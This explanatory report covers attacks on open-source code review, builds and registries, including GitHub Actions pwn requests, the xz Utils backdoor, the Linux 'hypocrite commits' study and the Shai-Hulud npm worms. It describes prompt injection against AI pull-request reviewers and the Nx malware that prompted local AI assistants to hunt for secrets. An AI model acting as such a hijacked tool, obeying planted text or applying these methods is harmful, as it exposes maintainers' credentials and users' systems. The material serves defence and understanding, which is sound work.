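# Automated attacks on open-source code review, builds, moderation and incident response

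## How open-source code is reviewed, built, published and withdrawn

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change. Most modern programs contain a lot of it as packages, ready-made components that do one job, such as handling dates or compressing files. The public catalogue ecosyste.ms tracks 12.1 million open-source packages and 1.9 million maintainers, the people authorized to accept changes to a project and publish its releases. Developers usually download packages from a registry, a public service that stores them by name and version number. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python.

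A programmer's edit goes through several checks before it reaches users' machines. Maintainers review the change, servers test and package it, and registries look for malware. When a bad release gets through, responders withdraw it. Each check needs some access to work, and an attacker who takes over the check gets that access.

A small bug fix shows where people have access to an open-source project. Suppose a JavaScript date library fails on 29 February, and a user the maintainers have never met writes a fix.

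### The pull request

A stranger has no right to change an open-source library directly. On GitHub, the largest code host, anyone with an account can instead make a copy of a public project (a fork), edit it, and propose the change in a pull request, which the maintainers can inspect before they merge it into the project's own code.

GitHub may start work on the pull request within seconds. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, runs workflows, which are scripted jobs that start when something happens in a project. The date library might have one that runs its tests whenever a pull request arrives. Workflows run on a build server, or runner, which is usually a temporary virtual machine that GitHub supplies. To let the workflow act on the project, GitHub issues each run a token, a secret string that lets a program act for an account. Depending on the token's permissions, the run can read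 the code, post a comment or push changes. Many projects also store other secrets for workflows to use, such as a cloud password or a token for publishing to npm.

Testing new code requires running it, so an outsider's pull request can cause code to run before anyone has read it. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that commands can sit not only in source files but also in build scripts, test commands, configuration files and dependencies, and that under the ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, even the workflow file comes from the proposed change. GitHub therefore gives such runs from forks a read-only token and withholds the project's other secrets. An attacker can still get free computing time, but mostly little else. To limit that abuse, GitHub (2021) began requiring someone with write access to approve workflow runs from first-time contributors. The approver can judge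 the request by the proposed change and the account's history, but an account no longer counts as a first-time contributor after one accepted change, even a typo correction.

### Workflows with the project's own permissions

Some jobs need more than a read-only token, such as labelling incoming pull requests automatically or running a test that requires a password. For these, GitHub offers a second trigger, `pull_request_target`. An outsider's pull request starts the workflow, but the job runs with the project's own permissions and can access its secrets. As a safeguard, GitHub takes both the workflow and the code from the project's main branch, so none of the outsider's code runs.

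Maintainers undo the safeguard when they add a step that fetches the stranger's version, usually to test it. In the example in GitHub's documentation, a privileged workflow fetches the pull request and then runs the project's usual test command. The file that defines that command comes from the pull request, so whoever wrote the pull request controls what the build server does and can reach the project's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request".

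A workflow that mentions no secrets is still vulnerable, even though it looks safe. *GitHub Actions is a trap* (Cipriani, 2026) explains that the trigger supplies a token anyway, and that `actions/checkout`, GitHub's standard component for fetching code, leaves credentials on the build server unless the workflow's author turns that off.

Some workflows paste a pull request's title or branch name into a command line, so an attacker can run a command by writing it there with the right punctuation. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) examined the code repositories of PyPI projects and found this pattern, called template injection, in 21,166 of them and dangerous triggers in 7,025. These are upper bounds, because the count covers only workflow files and settings elsewhere might block an attack. But both patterns have caused real vulnerabilities. Of the 49 security advisories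 about GitHub Actions in GitHub's database, Nesbitt assigned 27 to template injection and 8 to dangerous triggers.

In June GitHub (2026) released a version of `actions/checkout` that stops with an error when a privileged workflow tries to fetch a fork's pull request in one of the most common ways. Workflows can still fetch the same code with other commands. GitHub then announced that it would block the `pull_request_target` trigger by default in public repositories unless a project's own policy explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026).

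### Review and merge

If the tests pass, a maintainer reads the change and decides whether to merge it, based on the altered lines, the test results, the stranger's explanation and any track record the stranger has. This is plenty of evidence for judging a one-line date correction, but it is less adequate for a large change or one that includes files no person can read, such as compressed test data.

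Once a maintainer merges a stranger's code, it is treated as trusted and runs in workflows that start on a push to the project. These workflows can reach secrets and usually hold a token with write permission. The Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* rates them as low risk despite this access, because only trusted people can push.

An attacker can also use sockpuppets, which are false accounts that make one actor look like several independent people, to praise a change or complain that it is taking too long. Some projects now have an AI system read incoming pull requests and bug reports. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an AI system will read it and writes it so that the system treats it as instructions.

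Review quality depends on who is available to review, and often that is one person. Open Source Security (2025) found that about 7 million of the 11.8 million projects then covered by ecosyste.ms had a single maintainer, and that the number was unknown for another 4 million. About half of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads a month also had one maintainer. Commit, a company that scores packages for trustworthiness, reported in *State of npm Supply Chain Trust* (2026) that seven of the ten most downloaded npm packages had only one. Maintainer lists are an imperfect guide to who reviews changes, since a listed person may be inactive and an unlisted contributor may read every change. Still, a lone maintainer has no colleague with equal rights to check their changes or notice a stolen account. A stolen account often gives access to several packages, since about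 900,000 people maintain the more than 4 million single-maintainer packages on npm.

Most people affected by a maintainer's decision have never heard of the project. *Transitive trust* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a package with 800 direct and indirect dependencies, which works only because each maintainer in the network chose their dependencies reasonably well. Nobody designed that network or audited it as a whole.

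### Build, signature and publication

A maintainer now marks the corrected code as version 1.2.1 with a version tag, a movable name for a particular state of the code. The tag starts the release workflow.

Workflows consist largely of other people's components, and most refer to those components by tag, which can be moved to a different version of the code. Workflows that used the `v4` tag of `actions/checkout` were due to receive GitHub's safer behaviour automatically in July 2026, when GitHub applied its fix to older versions. Workflows that named a commit hash, a fingerprint of one exact state of the code, kept the old behaviour until someone updated them. An attacker who controlled a component could move its tag in the same way and reach every project that relies on that tag. Nesbitt found components without a fixed hash in 85,774 PyPI project repositories.

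The release workflow turns the source code into the file that users download. In many projects no person makes a decision at this stage, and the only check is that the tests pass. The workflow also exposes the publishing credentials to the build tools, their dependencies, and any files that earlier runs saved in a shared cache.

For years, projects usually published packages with a registry token stored among their secrets. Anyone who copied the token could publish from any machine until somebody revoked it. Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a short-lived identity for one workflow. The date library's maintainers register the file `release.yml` in their repository with npm as the workflow allowed to publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity, and npm checks it against what the maintainers registered. npm, PyPI and several other registries support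 this, according to GitHub, and if a package suddenly stops using it, that is a hint to investigators that someone is publishing with a stolen token. Nesbitt's count nonetheless flagged 44,181 repositories that still relied on stored tokens.

The release can also carry a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source, workflow and build service produced the package. For the date library, it would list the library's repository, `release.yml` and GitHub's build server. Users can then recognise an impostor's copy from another source. An attestation does not prove that the workflow ran the code the maintainers intended. SLSA, a project that publishes a standard for grading how well build processes resist tampering, made this point about an attack in May 2026. The malicious packages carried valid attestations because the attacker's code had run inside the real release workflow.

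A reproducible build gives identical output from the same source, so an outside party can check version 1.2.1 by building it on another machine and comparing the result with the file on npm. If they differ, something other than the public source went into the release. The comparison won't detect malicious code that a maintainer has merged into the source, because both builds contain it.

### The registry and the user's machine

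When the file arrives, the registry checks that the publisher has rights to the package name, but it does not review the code as a maintainer would. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on finding malicious Python packages with language models, notes that PyPI lets anyone upload a package.

GitHub, which owns npm, scans every version published there for malware. More than 30,000 packages arrive each day, and hundreds of them contain malicious code. A person confirms each detection before GitHub acts on it, because even a one per cent rate of false alarms would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. This check causes some delay, and scanners also miss some malware. *CHASE* cites a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and remained on PyPI from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024. By then it had been downloaded 37,100 times.

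Finally, the user types `npm install`, and npm fetches the date library and everything it depends on. Until recently, this step could also run install scripts, which are small programs that package authors attach for npm to run before, during or after installation. A few packages need them, mostly to compile parts for the user's particular machine. But npm ran the scripts of every direct and indirect dependency by default, which Nesbitt (2026) complained about in *npm's defaults are bad*. The scripts ran with the user's permissions, so they could read any passwords and tokens the user could. On a build server, these might include the secrets for publishing other packages.

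GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the end of that default with version 12 of npm in July 2026. Version 12 runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project has approved them. Robert points out that pnpm, a rival installer, had made the same change eighteen months earlier. Blocking install scripts removes the attacker's quickest route, but malicious code in the body of a package still runs once a program uses the package.

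### Withdrawing a bad release

Now suppose version 1.2.2 of the date library turns out to contain code that steals passwords. A user might notice odd network traffic, a security company's scanner might flag the file, or the maintainer might find a release that nobody on the project made. The report goes to the maintainers, the registry or both, and someone has to triage it, which means deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is. The best evidence usually comes from comparing the suspect file with the public source and the previous release. This takes skill and time, and the same few people also have to handle false or trivial reports.

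Removal is mainly up to the registry's staff, because they control the downloads. They can delete a version, and PyPI's administrators can also quarantine a project while they investigate. Neither step affects copies already on users' machines.

The maintainers next rotate their credentials, which means replacing passwords, keys and tokens so that stolen copies stop working. They have to list every secret the attacker's code could have reached, and it is easy to miss one. If they replace the npm token but forget a GitHub token with write permission, the attacker can change the release workflow and publish version 1.2.3. Users who installed 1.2.2 also have to find and replace their own exposed secrets. Some tools speed this up. In March 2026, for example, GitHub expanded a service that lets people who find leaked GitHub tokens have them revoked.

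A public advisory lists which versions are bad and what to do about them. GitHub lists compromised packages in its Advisory Database, and Dependabot, its dependency-monitoring tool, alerts the projects that use them. Other advisories warn of a method of attack. In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, written for the Open Source Security Foundation, Robinson (2026) described a campaign against poorly configured workflows while it was still going on, and told maintainers to rotate any token those workflows might have exposed.

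The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that writes security guidance, advises projects to agree on roles, communication and escalation paths before an incident. If a project has only one maintainer, that person has to fill every role, even though the attacker may have just stolen their account.

### Automated attackers

One kind of automated attacker is a worm, a self-spreading program that follows instructions its author wrote in advance. Once on a developer's machine, it collects the credentials there and uses them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages. The best-known case is the Shai-Hulud campaign, which GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes as spreading through compromised credentials and malicious install scripts.

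In other attacks, a person picks the victim and decides when to stop, but uses AI tools for parts of the work, such as searching for targets or writing code and messages. An AI agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps. It can read a project's workflows, try one approach, read the error message and try another. Outsiders often find it hard to tell an agent from a person with good tools, because the logs record pull requests and commands but seldom who decided on them. Robinson's advisory calls the "hackerbot-claw" campaign autonomous, but that label alone doesn't establish how much an AI system decided.

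Automation lets an attacker target far more projects. Nesbitt found dangerous triggers in 7,025 PyPI project repositories. Reading through them at ten minutes each would take one person about 1,170 hours, but a program can scan them all and open a pull request wherever the pattern looks promising. Because each attempt takes so little effort, attackers can accept a low success rate and keep trying for months, and each attempt may take up a maintainer's evening. Attackers also benefit from speed, because they want projects to adopt a malicious release before anyone notices it. Dependabot therefore now waits until a release is three days old before it proposes a routine update.

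The flaws are mostly old. GitHub's security researchers described the pwn request in a 2021 blog post, and Cipriani found one of that post's bad examples, word for word, in a workflow that attackers exploited in 2026. The request to change the credential default in `actions/checkout` also dates from 2021. Prompt injection against AI reviewers is newer, but it exploits the familiar mistake of letting a stranger's text reach a program that holds the project's secrets.

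## The xz Utils backdoor: a maintainer deceived and a release altered

The attack on xz Utils involved almost no automation, which makes it a useful baseline for judging what automation changes. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan did mostly useful work for the small compression project and became one of its maintainers, then hid a backdoor in two of its releases. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, exposed it on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a post to a public security mailing list.

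Lasse Collin designed xz's file format with some help between 2005 and 2008 and then maintained the software unpaid. Nearly every Linux system came to depend on it. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) lists package installers and the Linux kernel among the programs that use it. The project stayed tiny, with about ten active people on its chat channel, according to *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025).

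### Patches and pressure

Jia Tan's first patch reached the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021 and added a small file of editor settings. The second, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. The programmer Russ Cox, who reconstructed the campaign in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), finds nothing wrong with these early patches even in hindsight. A change the same account made to libarchive, a different project, in November 2021 looks worse. It replaced a print function with a less secure one, and libarchive's maintainers merged it. Lins and colleagues could not establish whether this change was related to xz.

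The complaints started on 22 April 2022, when someone called Jigar Kumar wrote that "patches spend years on this mailing list", although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised the same day for being slow and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. In June Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest. Collin denied this, but said that long-term mental health issues limited what he could do and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and then asked why Collin didn't hand the project over. On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

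Kumar and Ens were probably sockpuppets. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new people on the mailing list during this phase, compared with 29 before it, and six of the eight never appeared in any other phase. Some of those six may have been ordinary users with one question. The effect of the pressure is also uncertain. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan before the harshest messages arrived, and Jia Tan might have earned it anyway by being helpful. But the complaints all supported the case for a new maintainer, and Jia Tan was the only candidate.

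Collin handed over rights gradually. He added Jia Tan to the project's GitHub organization in October 2022, and by 30 December Jia Tan was merging changes directly. Jia Tan published their first release, version 5.4.2, in March 2023.

Przymus and Durieux classified every line the account changed and found that most were documentation and translations. Such work attracts little scrutiny, and it relieved Collin of chores. During 2023 Jia Tan also answered users' questions, announced releases and looked after the build system. Collin's statement on the incident (2024) shows that the takeover was never complete. He alone controlled the project's original website and server, and Jia Tan had access only to what was on GitHub, though this was enough to publish releases.

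### The OSS-Fuzz change

OSS-Fuzz is a free Google service that tests important open-source programs by fuzzing, or feeding them malformed input to make them fail. Two days after publishing version 5.4.2, Jia Tan proposed a new contact address for OSS-Fuzz's reports of bugs in xz, so that they would go to Jia Tan. Collin approved the change.

In June 2023 an account in the name of Hans Jansen sent xz two patches that used indirect functions, or ifunc, which let a library choose the fastest version of a function for the user's processor when a program starts. Collin reworked the final patch and Jia Tan merged it. The gain in speed was small, but ifunc also lets a library run its own code before the system locks the table a program uses to find each function, and the backdoor later relied on this.

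In July Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to build xz without ifunc, because the feature clashed with a tool that detects memory errors, a clash that Lins and colleagues treat as real. A bot labelled the request "ready to merge", since Jia Tan had a record of contributions to xz and was now one of its listed contacts, and OSS-Fuzz soon accepted it. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of their project OSS-Fuzz tests. This rule is sensible when maintainers are honest, but it let Jia Tan switch off a test of xz.

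### A script in the archive but not in the repository

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several files to xz's tests. Compression software needs to be tested on odd and damaged files, and the project had long explained in its notes that many of its test files existed only as binary data, with no readable source. Two of the new files contained the backdoor in scrambled form. A reviewer who opened them would have seen nothing suspicious, but Freund found that no test in version 5.6.0 used them, which a reviewer could also have discovered by checking.

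The files were harmless until unpacked, and the script that unpacked them was only in the release archive. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora often build their packages from a source archive that a maintainer uploads with each release. The maintainer normally adds build scripts to this archive that are not in the repository, because other tools supply or generate them. GitHub makes a snapshot of the repository for every release, but xz also came with four archives that the maintainer prepared by hand. When Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 on 24 February, these four contained an altered copy of a standard build script. According to Lins and colleagues, Jia Tan had also set the repository to ignore that file so that nobody would add it by accident.

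Users who checked the archive's signature would have found it valid, because Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases. Comparing the archive with the repository would also have turned up many legitimate differences. Cox, who examined the altered file in *The xz attack shell script* (2024), thought its changes were plausible enough to pass a quick look. Malka proposes reproducible builds as a remedy, but they would have exposed the difference only if one of the builds had started from the repository.

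When a packager built xz from the archive, the altered script decoded one of the test files into a second script. The second script checked for a 64-bit x86 Linux system with the usual GNU tools and ifunc enabled, and for a Debian or RPM package build (RPM is the format Fedora and Red Hat use). If all these conditions were met, it added compiled code from the other test file to liblzma, xz's library. Otherwise, xz built normally. Freund suspected that the packaging condition was meant to frustrate investigators, since someone who compiled the same archive by hand would get a clean library.

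The target was OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to a server remotely. OpenSSH does not use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify its server program, sshd, to report to systemd, the program that starts a machine's services. The library they add for this, libsystemd, depended on liblzma, so sshd loaded the compression library every time it started. The library's ifunc code ran while the table of functions could still be changed. The backdoor substituted its own version of the function that checks a type of login key. Someone who connected with the attacker's secret key could then run any command, and logins still worked for everyone else. Arch Linux and Gentoo did not modify sshd in this way and were not exposed.

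Because of the packaging condition, Google's OSS-Fuzz tests would probably have missed the backdoor even if Jia Tan had not asked for ifunc to be disabled. Google's test builds were not Debian or RPM packages, and if they started from the repository, they lacked the trigger as well. The backdoor also would not install itself in a build without ifunc, so a contributor to Openwall's security mailing list (2024) suspected that ifunc served as a hidden switch for keeping it out of Google's tests. Disabling ifunc did leave the new ifunc code without fuzzing, and Cox believes the request may have been only groundwork, or even innocent.

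### The packagers

Debian added version 5.6.0 to its development branch two days after the release. Jia Tan also wrote to Richard Jones, who worked on Fedora at Red Hat. Jones (2024) recalled that Jia Tan was "very insistent" about the update and that Fedora's packagers worked with the project in good faith. He thought they would probably not have found the injected code even if they had spent days inspecting the archive.

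Routine testing turned up signs of the backdoor in early March, when people using Red Hat's distributions began to see errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects memory mistakes, at the function where the backdoor started. Jones saw them in his own projects. The packagers reported the errors to the maintainer, Jia Tan, as they would any bug. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a supposed fix that did not address the real cause. The next day Jia Tan replaced the two test files with repaired versions, saying that the originals contained random data and the new ones would be easier to recreate. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

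The Valgrind errors probably looked less alarming because the ifunc code also had a genuine bug. It had caused crashes on Gentoo since the day 5.6.0 was released, and a Gentoo developer discussed them with Jia Tan on Gentoo's bug tracker (2024). An obscure new feature that had already caused crashes on one distribution could plausibly cause Valgrind errors on another.

On 29 February, a developer who is not known to have been aware of the backdoor proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma automatically. Systemd's maintainers merged the change on 5 March. Once distributions adopted it, sshd would no longer have loaded liblzma, the library that carried the backdoor. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attacker knew the change was coming and hurried. On 25 March, Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1, and other unknown accounts supported the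 request. Debian updated two days later.

### Half a second

Freund had noticed Valgrind errors too, along with SSH logins that used a lot of processor time on his Debian systems. He timed a failing login attempt, which took 0.807 seconds with the new liblzma and 0.299 seconds without it. The backdoor's slow search through the program's function names caused the delay. Freund first thought that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then he found the same code in xz's own archives. He did not report it to xz because a maintainer seemed to be involved. On 28 March he wrote privately to Debian and to the distributions' shared security list, and he published his findings the next day.

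A lot of the discovery was luck. Freund would have had no delay to notice if the backdoor's search had been faster, and there would have been no Valgrind errors if its first version had been correct. He also happened to be running a development version of Debian during the few weeks when it contained the backdoor. The delay disappeared when he started sshd outside systemd, which could easily have ended the investigation.

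The review, the signature, the fuzzing and the packagers' own tests had not led anyone to suspect an attack. Several people had seen the Valgrind errors, but they reported them to the person who had caused them and accepted the fix. Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, measured a delay that most people would have ignored, connected it with the errors, and kept investigating until he could explain both.

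Fedora 40's packagers disabled the backdoor by accident when they rebuilt version 5.6.0 without ifunc to get rid of the Valgrind errors. They kept that build because Fedora 40 was then in its beta phase. The version that would become Fedora 41 received 5.6.1 with ifunc enabled. The backdoored releases also reached openSUSE Tumbleweed, a continuously updated distribution, according to *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* by the Linux news site LWN. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

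The clean-up took about two months. Debian went back to older xz code the day Freund reported the problem, then stopped its package builds to reinstall the build machines. GitHub suspended Jia Tan's and Collin's accounts, and restored Collin's on 2 April. Collin had to review almost three years of changes, eight of which turned out to be malicious. He published his review and a clean release on 29 May.

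### The "hypocrite commits" study

Collin was a tired volunteer reviewing a trusted colleague's work. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota had tried to find out how review works in a project with many more reviewers. They sent deliberately faulty patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

Wu and Lu, in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, defined a hypocrite commit as a small patch that fixes a minor problem and introduces a much worse one. Many vulnerabilities need several conditions at once, and the Linux kernel contains thousands of places where only one is missing. They concentrated on use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Their tools listed about 5,600 candidate places. The researchers looked through 200 by hand and chose three,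 which took one researcher less than a week. Each patch changed fewer than five lines and fixed a real flaw, such as a memory leak. The researchers used false identities and said they had made sure the patches would stay in email and never enter the kernel's code.

The researchers concluded that the method was practical. The programme committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the paper, later examined the patches and disagreed. In its 2021 statement, the committee counted five patches from two Gmail addresses. The researchers had sent one by mistake, and another was a valid fix, which the kernel's developers accepted. The developers accepted none of the three faulty patches, although not always because they had seen the bug. The committee found the paper's account misleading in places and its evidence for the main claims unconvincing.

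The paper's historical figures are more useful than the experiment. Wu and Lu collected use-after-free bugs in kernel patches from 2015 to 2020 and compared those that reviewers blocked with those they missed. Reviewers caught 56.6 per cent of the bugs in the baseline group, but only 19.4 per cent of those that depended on two parts of the kernel running at the same time. The true rates may be lower because undiscovered bugs are not counted. These bugs were ordinary mistakes, whereas an attacker could choose the kind that reviewers miss most often and try again after each rejection.

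The main objection was that the kernel's developers had not consented to take part. Wu and Lu replied that they were studying a process, not individuals, and that they had kept the patches short to save reviewers' time. They also had a letter from the university's ethics board saying that this was not research on human subjects. But they had asked the board only after the conference accepted the paper, and the committee later found that they had given the board too little detail. It concluded that the study broke established guidelines for computer research, and that an experiment on a simulated project would have taught as much with far less risk.

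The affair became a public dispute in April 2021, when another researcher from the same university sent the kernel a faulty patch as part of an unrelated project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, took it for another deliberately faulty patch and replied, "Please stop submitting known-invalid patches," according to LWN. He asked the other developers to refuse the university's patches and review all its earlier ones. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then had to re-examine 435 changes, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The board found that none of the deliberately faulty code had entered the main kernel.

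Wu and Lu withdrew the paper on 26 April. In their letter to the conference (2021) they apologised for wasting the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission", and said they did not want the study to become a model for others. The conference set up an ethics review committee for future papers.

The study offers little guidance on how to stop someone like Jia Tan. The kernel's reviewers read a stranger's patches line by line, whereas Jia Tan could merge changes without anyone's approval and put the decisive lines in a file outside the repository. But in both cases, withdrawing trust meant checking much more than the known bad changes. Three faulty patches that nobody merged led to a review of 435 changes, and eight malicious commits led to a review of nearly three years' work.

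### Who did it, and what it cost

Nobody has publicly identified the person or people behind Jia Tan, and Mastronardi (2026) argues in *Half a Second* that nobody may ever do so. Nobody knows whether one person ran the account, or whether the same people also wrote as Kumar, Ens and Jansen. Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between the accounts, but the accounts all helped the same plan and left almost no other trace, which suggests a connection. Freund thought it less likely that someone had broken into an honest developer's computer, because Jia Tan had discussed the false fixes on several mailing lists.

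The backdoor's intended use is also unclear. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* points out that nobody has seen the attacker send any code through it. There are signs of wider plans. In late February 2024 Jia Tan sabotaged xz's support for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. This was unrelated to the SSH backdoor, and Cox cannot explain it. In March Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a joint maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel, apparently in good faith. Whoever ran the campaign was able to work for years without a return, which a government, a well-funded criminal group or a very patient individual could do.

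The campaign lasted two years and five months, from the first patch to Freund's post. Jia Tan needed fourteen months to gain the right to merge changes and waited almost fourteen more before adding the backdoor. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by the account across several projects. The backdoor was in circulation for only 34 days, mostly in test versions, and the attacker lost the Jia Tan identity.

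Some of this work was easy to automate even then. Przymus and Durieux found signs that Jia Tan used a grammar checker to find typos and translation software to produce texts in many languages. They expect language models to make believable contributions even easier to produce. In a later test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent used similar social methods. Software cannot do much to shorten the fourteen months it took Collin to trust a newcomer, but an automated attacker could spend those months on hundreds of projects at once instead of the one or two a human can manage.

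## The Shai-Hulud worms: malicious packages that spread themselves

In about a week in September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud, after the sandworms in the novel *Dune*, gained access to publish nearly 200 npm packages by stealing tokens from people who already had that access. It therefore did not need to earn a maintainer's trust, as Jia Tan had. No AI system made any of the worm's decisions. Its successors used the same basic cycle but spread in new ways, and some could delete a victim's files when responders tried to cut off their access.

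### The Nx compromise

AI tools did play a part in an attack three weeks earlier, on 26 August 2025, when an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software projects. Their install script searched the victim's machine for AI command-line assistants (Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q) and prompted them to find files that might contain secrets. The script then posted the results in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. Berrueta reports in *Shai Hulud Software Supply Chain Attack* that the security company Socket called this one of the first documented supply-chain attacks to use such tools.

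GitHub disabled the repositories the next day, but the secrets had been public for about eight hours. On 28 August the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. According to Berrueta, the attack affected 400 users and organizations and more than 5,500 repositories. The malware also edited settings files so that opening a terminal would shut the computer down.

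The Nx malware did not copy itself into other packages. Berrueta suspects it was a trial run for Shai-Hulud, since both used install scripts and posted secrets in public repositories. Berrueta lists the people behind Shai-Hulud as unknown.

### How the September worm spread

According to Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the first victim was probably a developer who fell for a phishing email that imitated npm and asked them to update their login settings. Once the attacker had published one infected package, the worm could spread on its own.

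If a maintainer of the date library installs that package, npm runs its install script, which starts the worm. The worm reads the places where developers usually keep tokens and downloads TruffleHog, a legitimate tool for finding secrets in files. It then creates a public repository called "Shai-Hulud" in the maintainer's GitHub account and posts its findings there, where other criminals can read them too. Trend Micro found that the worm also added a workflow to the victim's projects to send out their stored secrets, and made public copies of private repositories.

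If the worm finds an npm token, it logs in to the registry as the maintainer and gets a list of their packages. It downloads each one, adds itself and an install script, and publishes a new version. The date library is now infected, and the cycle starts again when another publisher installs it.

None of these steps requires judgement. Tokens are in predictable places, and the registry lets anyone with a valid token list and publish packages. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that a language model helped write one of the worm's scripts, because the script contained explanatory comments and emojis. This is weak evidence, since people write those too, and it concerns only how the attacker wrote the worm.

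Counts of compromised packages differ, even on the same day. On 23 September, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reported over 500, while CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported over 180. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* says the worm infected 195 packages but published more than 500 malicious versions of them, which probably explains the difference. Neither count measures how many machines were infected. Trend Micro had detected no infections among its customers when it published its analysis.

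GitHub learned of the attack on 14 September. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, npm removed the infected releases and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the malware. The block stopped infected machines from publishing the worm, even with a valid token, but it depended on recognising the worm's code, which an attacker could change.

### The second wave

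A new version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, appeared on 24 November 2025. Its script ran before installation instead of after, so the worm could start even if the installation later failed. It could infect up to 100 packages per publisher. If a machine had no GitHub token, the worm searched GitHub for secrets posted by its other copies and used a token stolen from another victim.

The worm also registered infected machines as build servers for a repository it had created, which let the attacker send them commands through GitHub. Datadog's *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) found no sign, as of 25 November, that anyone had used this channel. But the software company Trigger.dev reported that an attacker with stolen access watched one of its engineers at work and then, on 25 November, spent ten minutes deliberately causing damage.

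The company Postman, which makes tools for software developers, published a timeline of its infection. Chehab, in *Root Cause Analysis*, gives the times in Pacific time; converted to UTC, they are:

| Time on 24 November (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:04 | The attacker compromises AsyncAPI packages that Postman uses |
| 05:00 | An automatic Postman build installs them |
| 05:15 | The worm has published three infected versions of each of 17 Postman packages |
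| 08:05 | Postman's staff report unusual releases |
| 08:32 | Postman revokes the stolen token |
| 10:11 | Postman has identified the infected packages and begins removing 13 of them |
| 15:56 | npm's staff remove the last four, which Postman could not remove because other packages depended on them |

The build had no lockfile, a record of the exact package versions to install, so it fetched the newest ones. It also had access to an npm token that could publish without a second login step. Chehab says the infected packages were available for about six hours, but the timeline implies nearly eleven for the last of them.

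The security company Aikido had flagged the AsyncAPI packages at about 03:16, almost two hours before Postman's build ran, according to CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack*. If npm had removed the packages when Aikido noticed them, the build could not have downloaded them from the registry.

Aikido counted 492 infected packages on 24 November. The next day Datadog combined the lists of seven companies and reached 796 packages and 1,092 versions, which is the better figure for the whole wave. The number of GitHub repositories holding stolen secrets is less certain. On 25 November Datadog found over 14,000 under more than 500 accounts, and Unit 42 reported over 25,000 under about 350. More repositories were still appearing, but that cannot explain why Unit 42 reported more repositories under fewer accounts. Neither account total equals the number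 of victims, because the worm sometimes posted one victim's secrets from another victim's account.

### What early removal achieves

An example with invented numbers shows why a few hours matter. Suppose each infected publisher leads to three more, spaced evenly over four hours. If the registry removes each bad release two hours after publication, only half of those infections happen, or 1.5 per publisher. If removal takes twelve hours, all three happen. The table starts with one infected publisher and counts in whole four-hour cycles.

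| Time since the first bad release | Total infected publishers, removal after 2 hours | Total infected publishers, removal after 12 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8 hours | 4.8 | 13 |
| 12 hours | 8.1 | 40 |

The totals are averages, so they include fractions. Removing each release after two hours prevents about four-fifths of the infections in the first twelve hours, but the outbreak still grows because each publisher infects more than one other. To make it shrink, the registry would have to remove each release within 80 minutes. Blocking all uploads of the worm works better because it also stops already infected machines from publishing it.

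Real outbreaks are less regular because most people who install a package publish nothing on npm, while one company's build server may hold a token for dozens of popular packages. New infections also fall once the worm has reached most publishers with suitable tokens.

### Mini Shai-Hulud and the public release of the code

GitHub warned in December 2025 that an attacker could save some of the tokens stolen in an outbreak and use them to start a new campaign weeks or months later.

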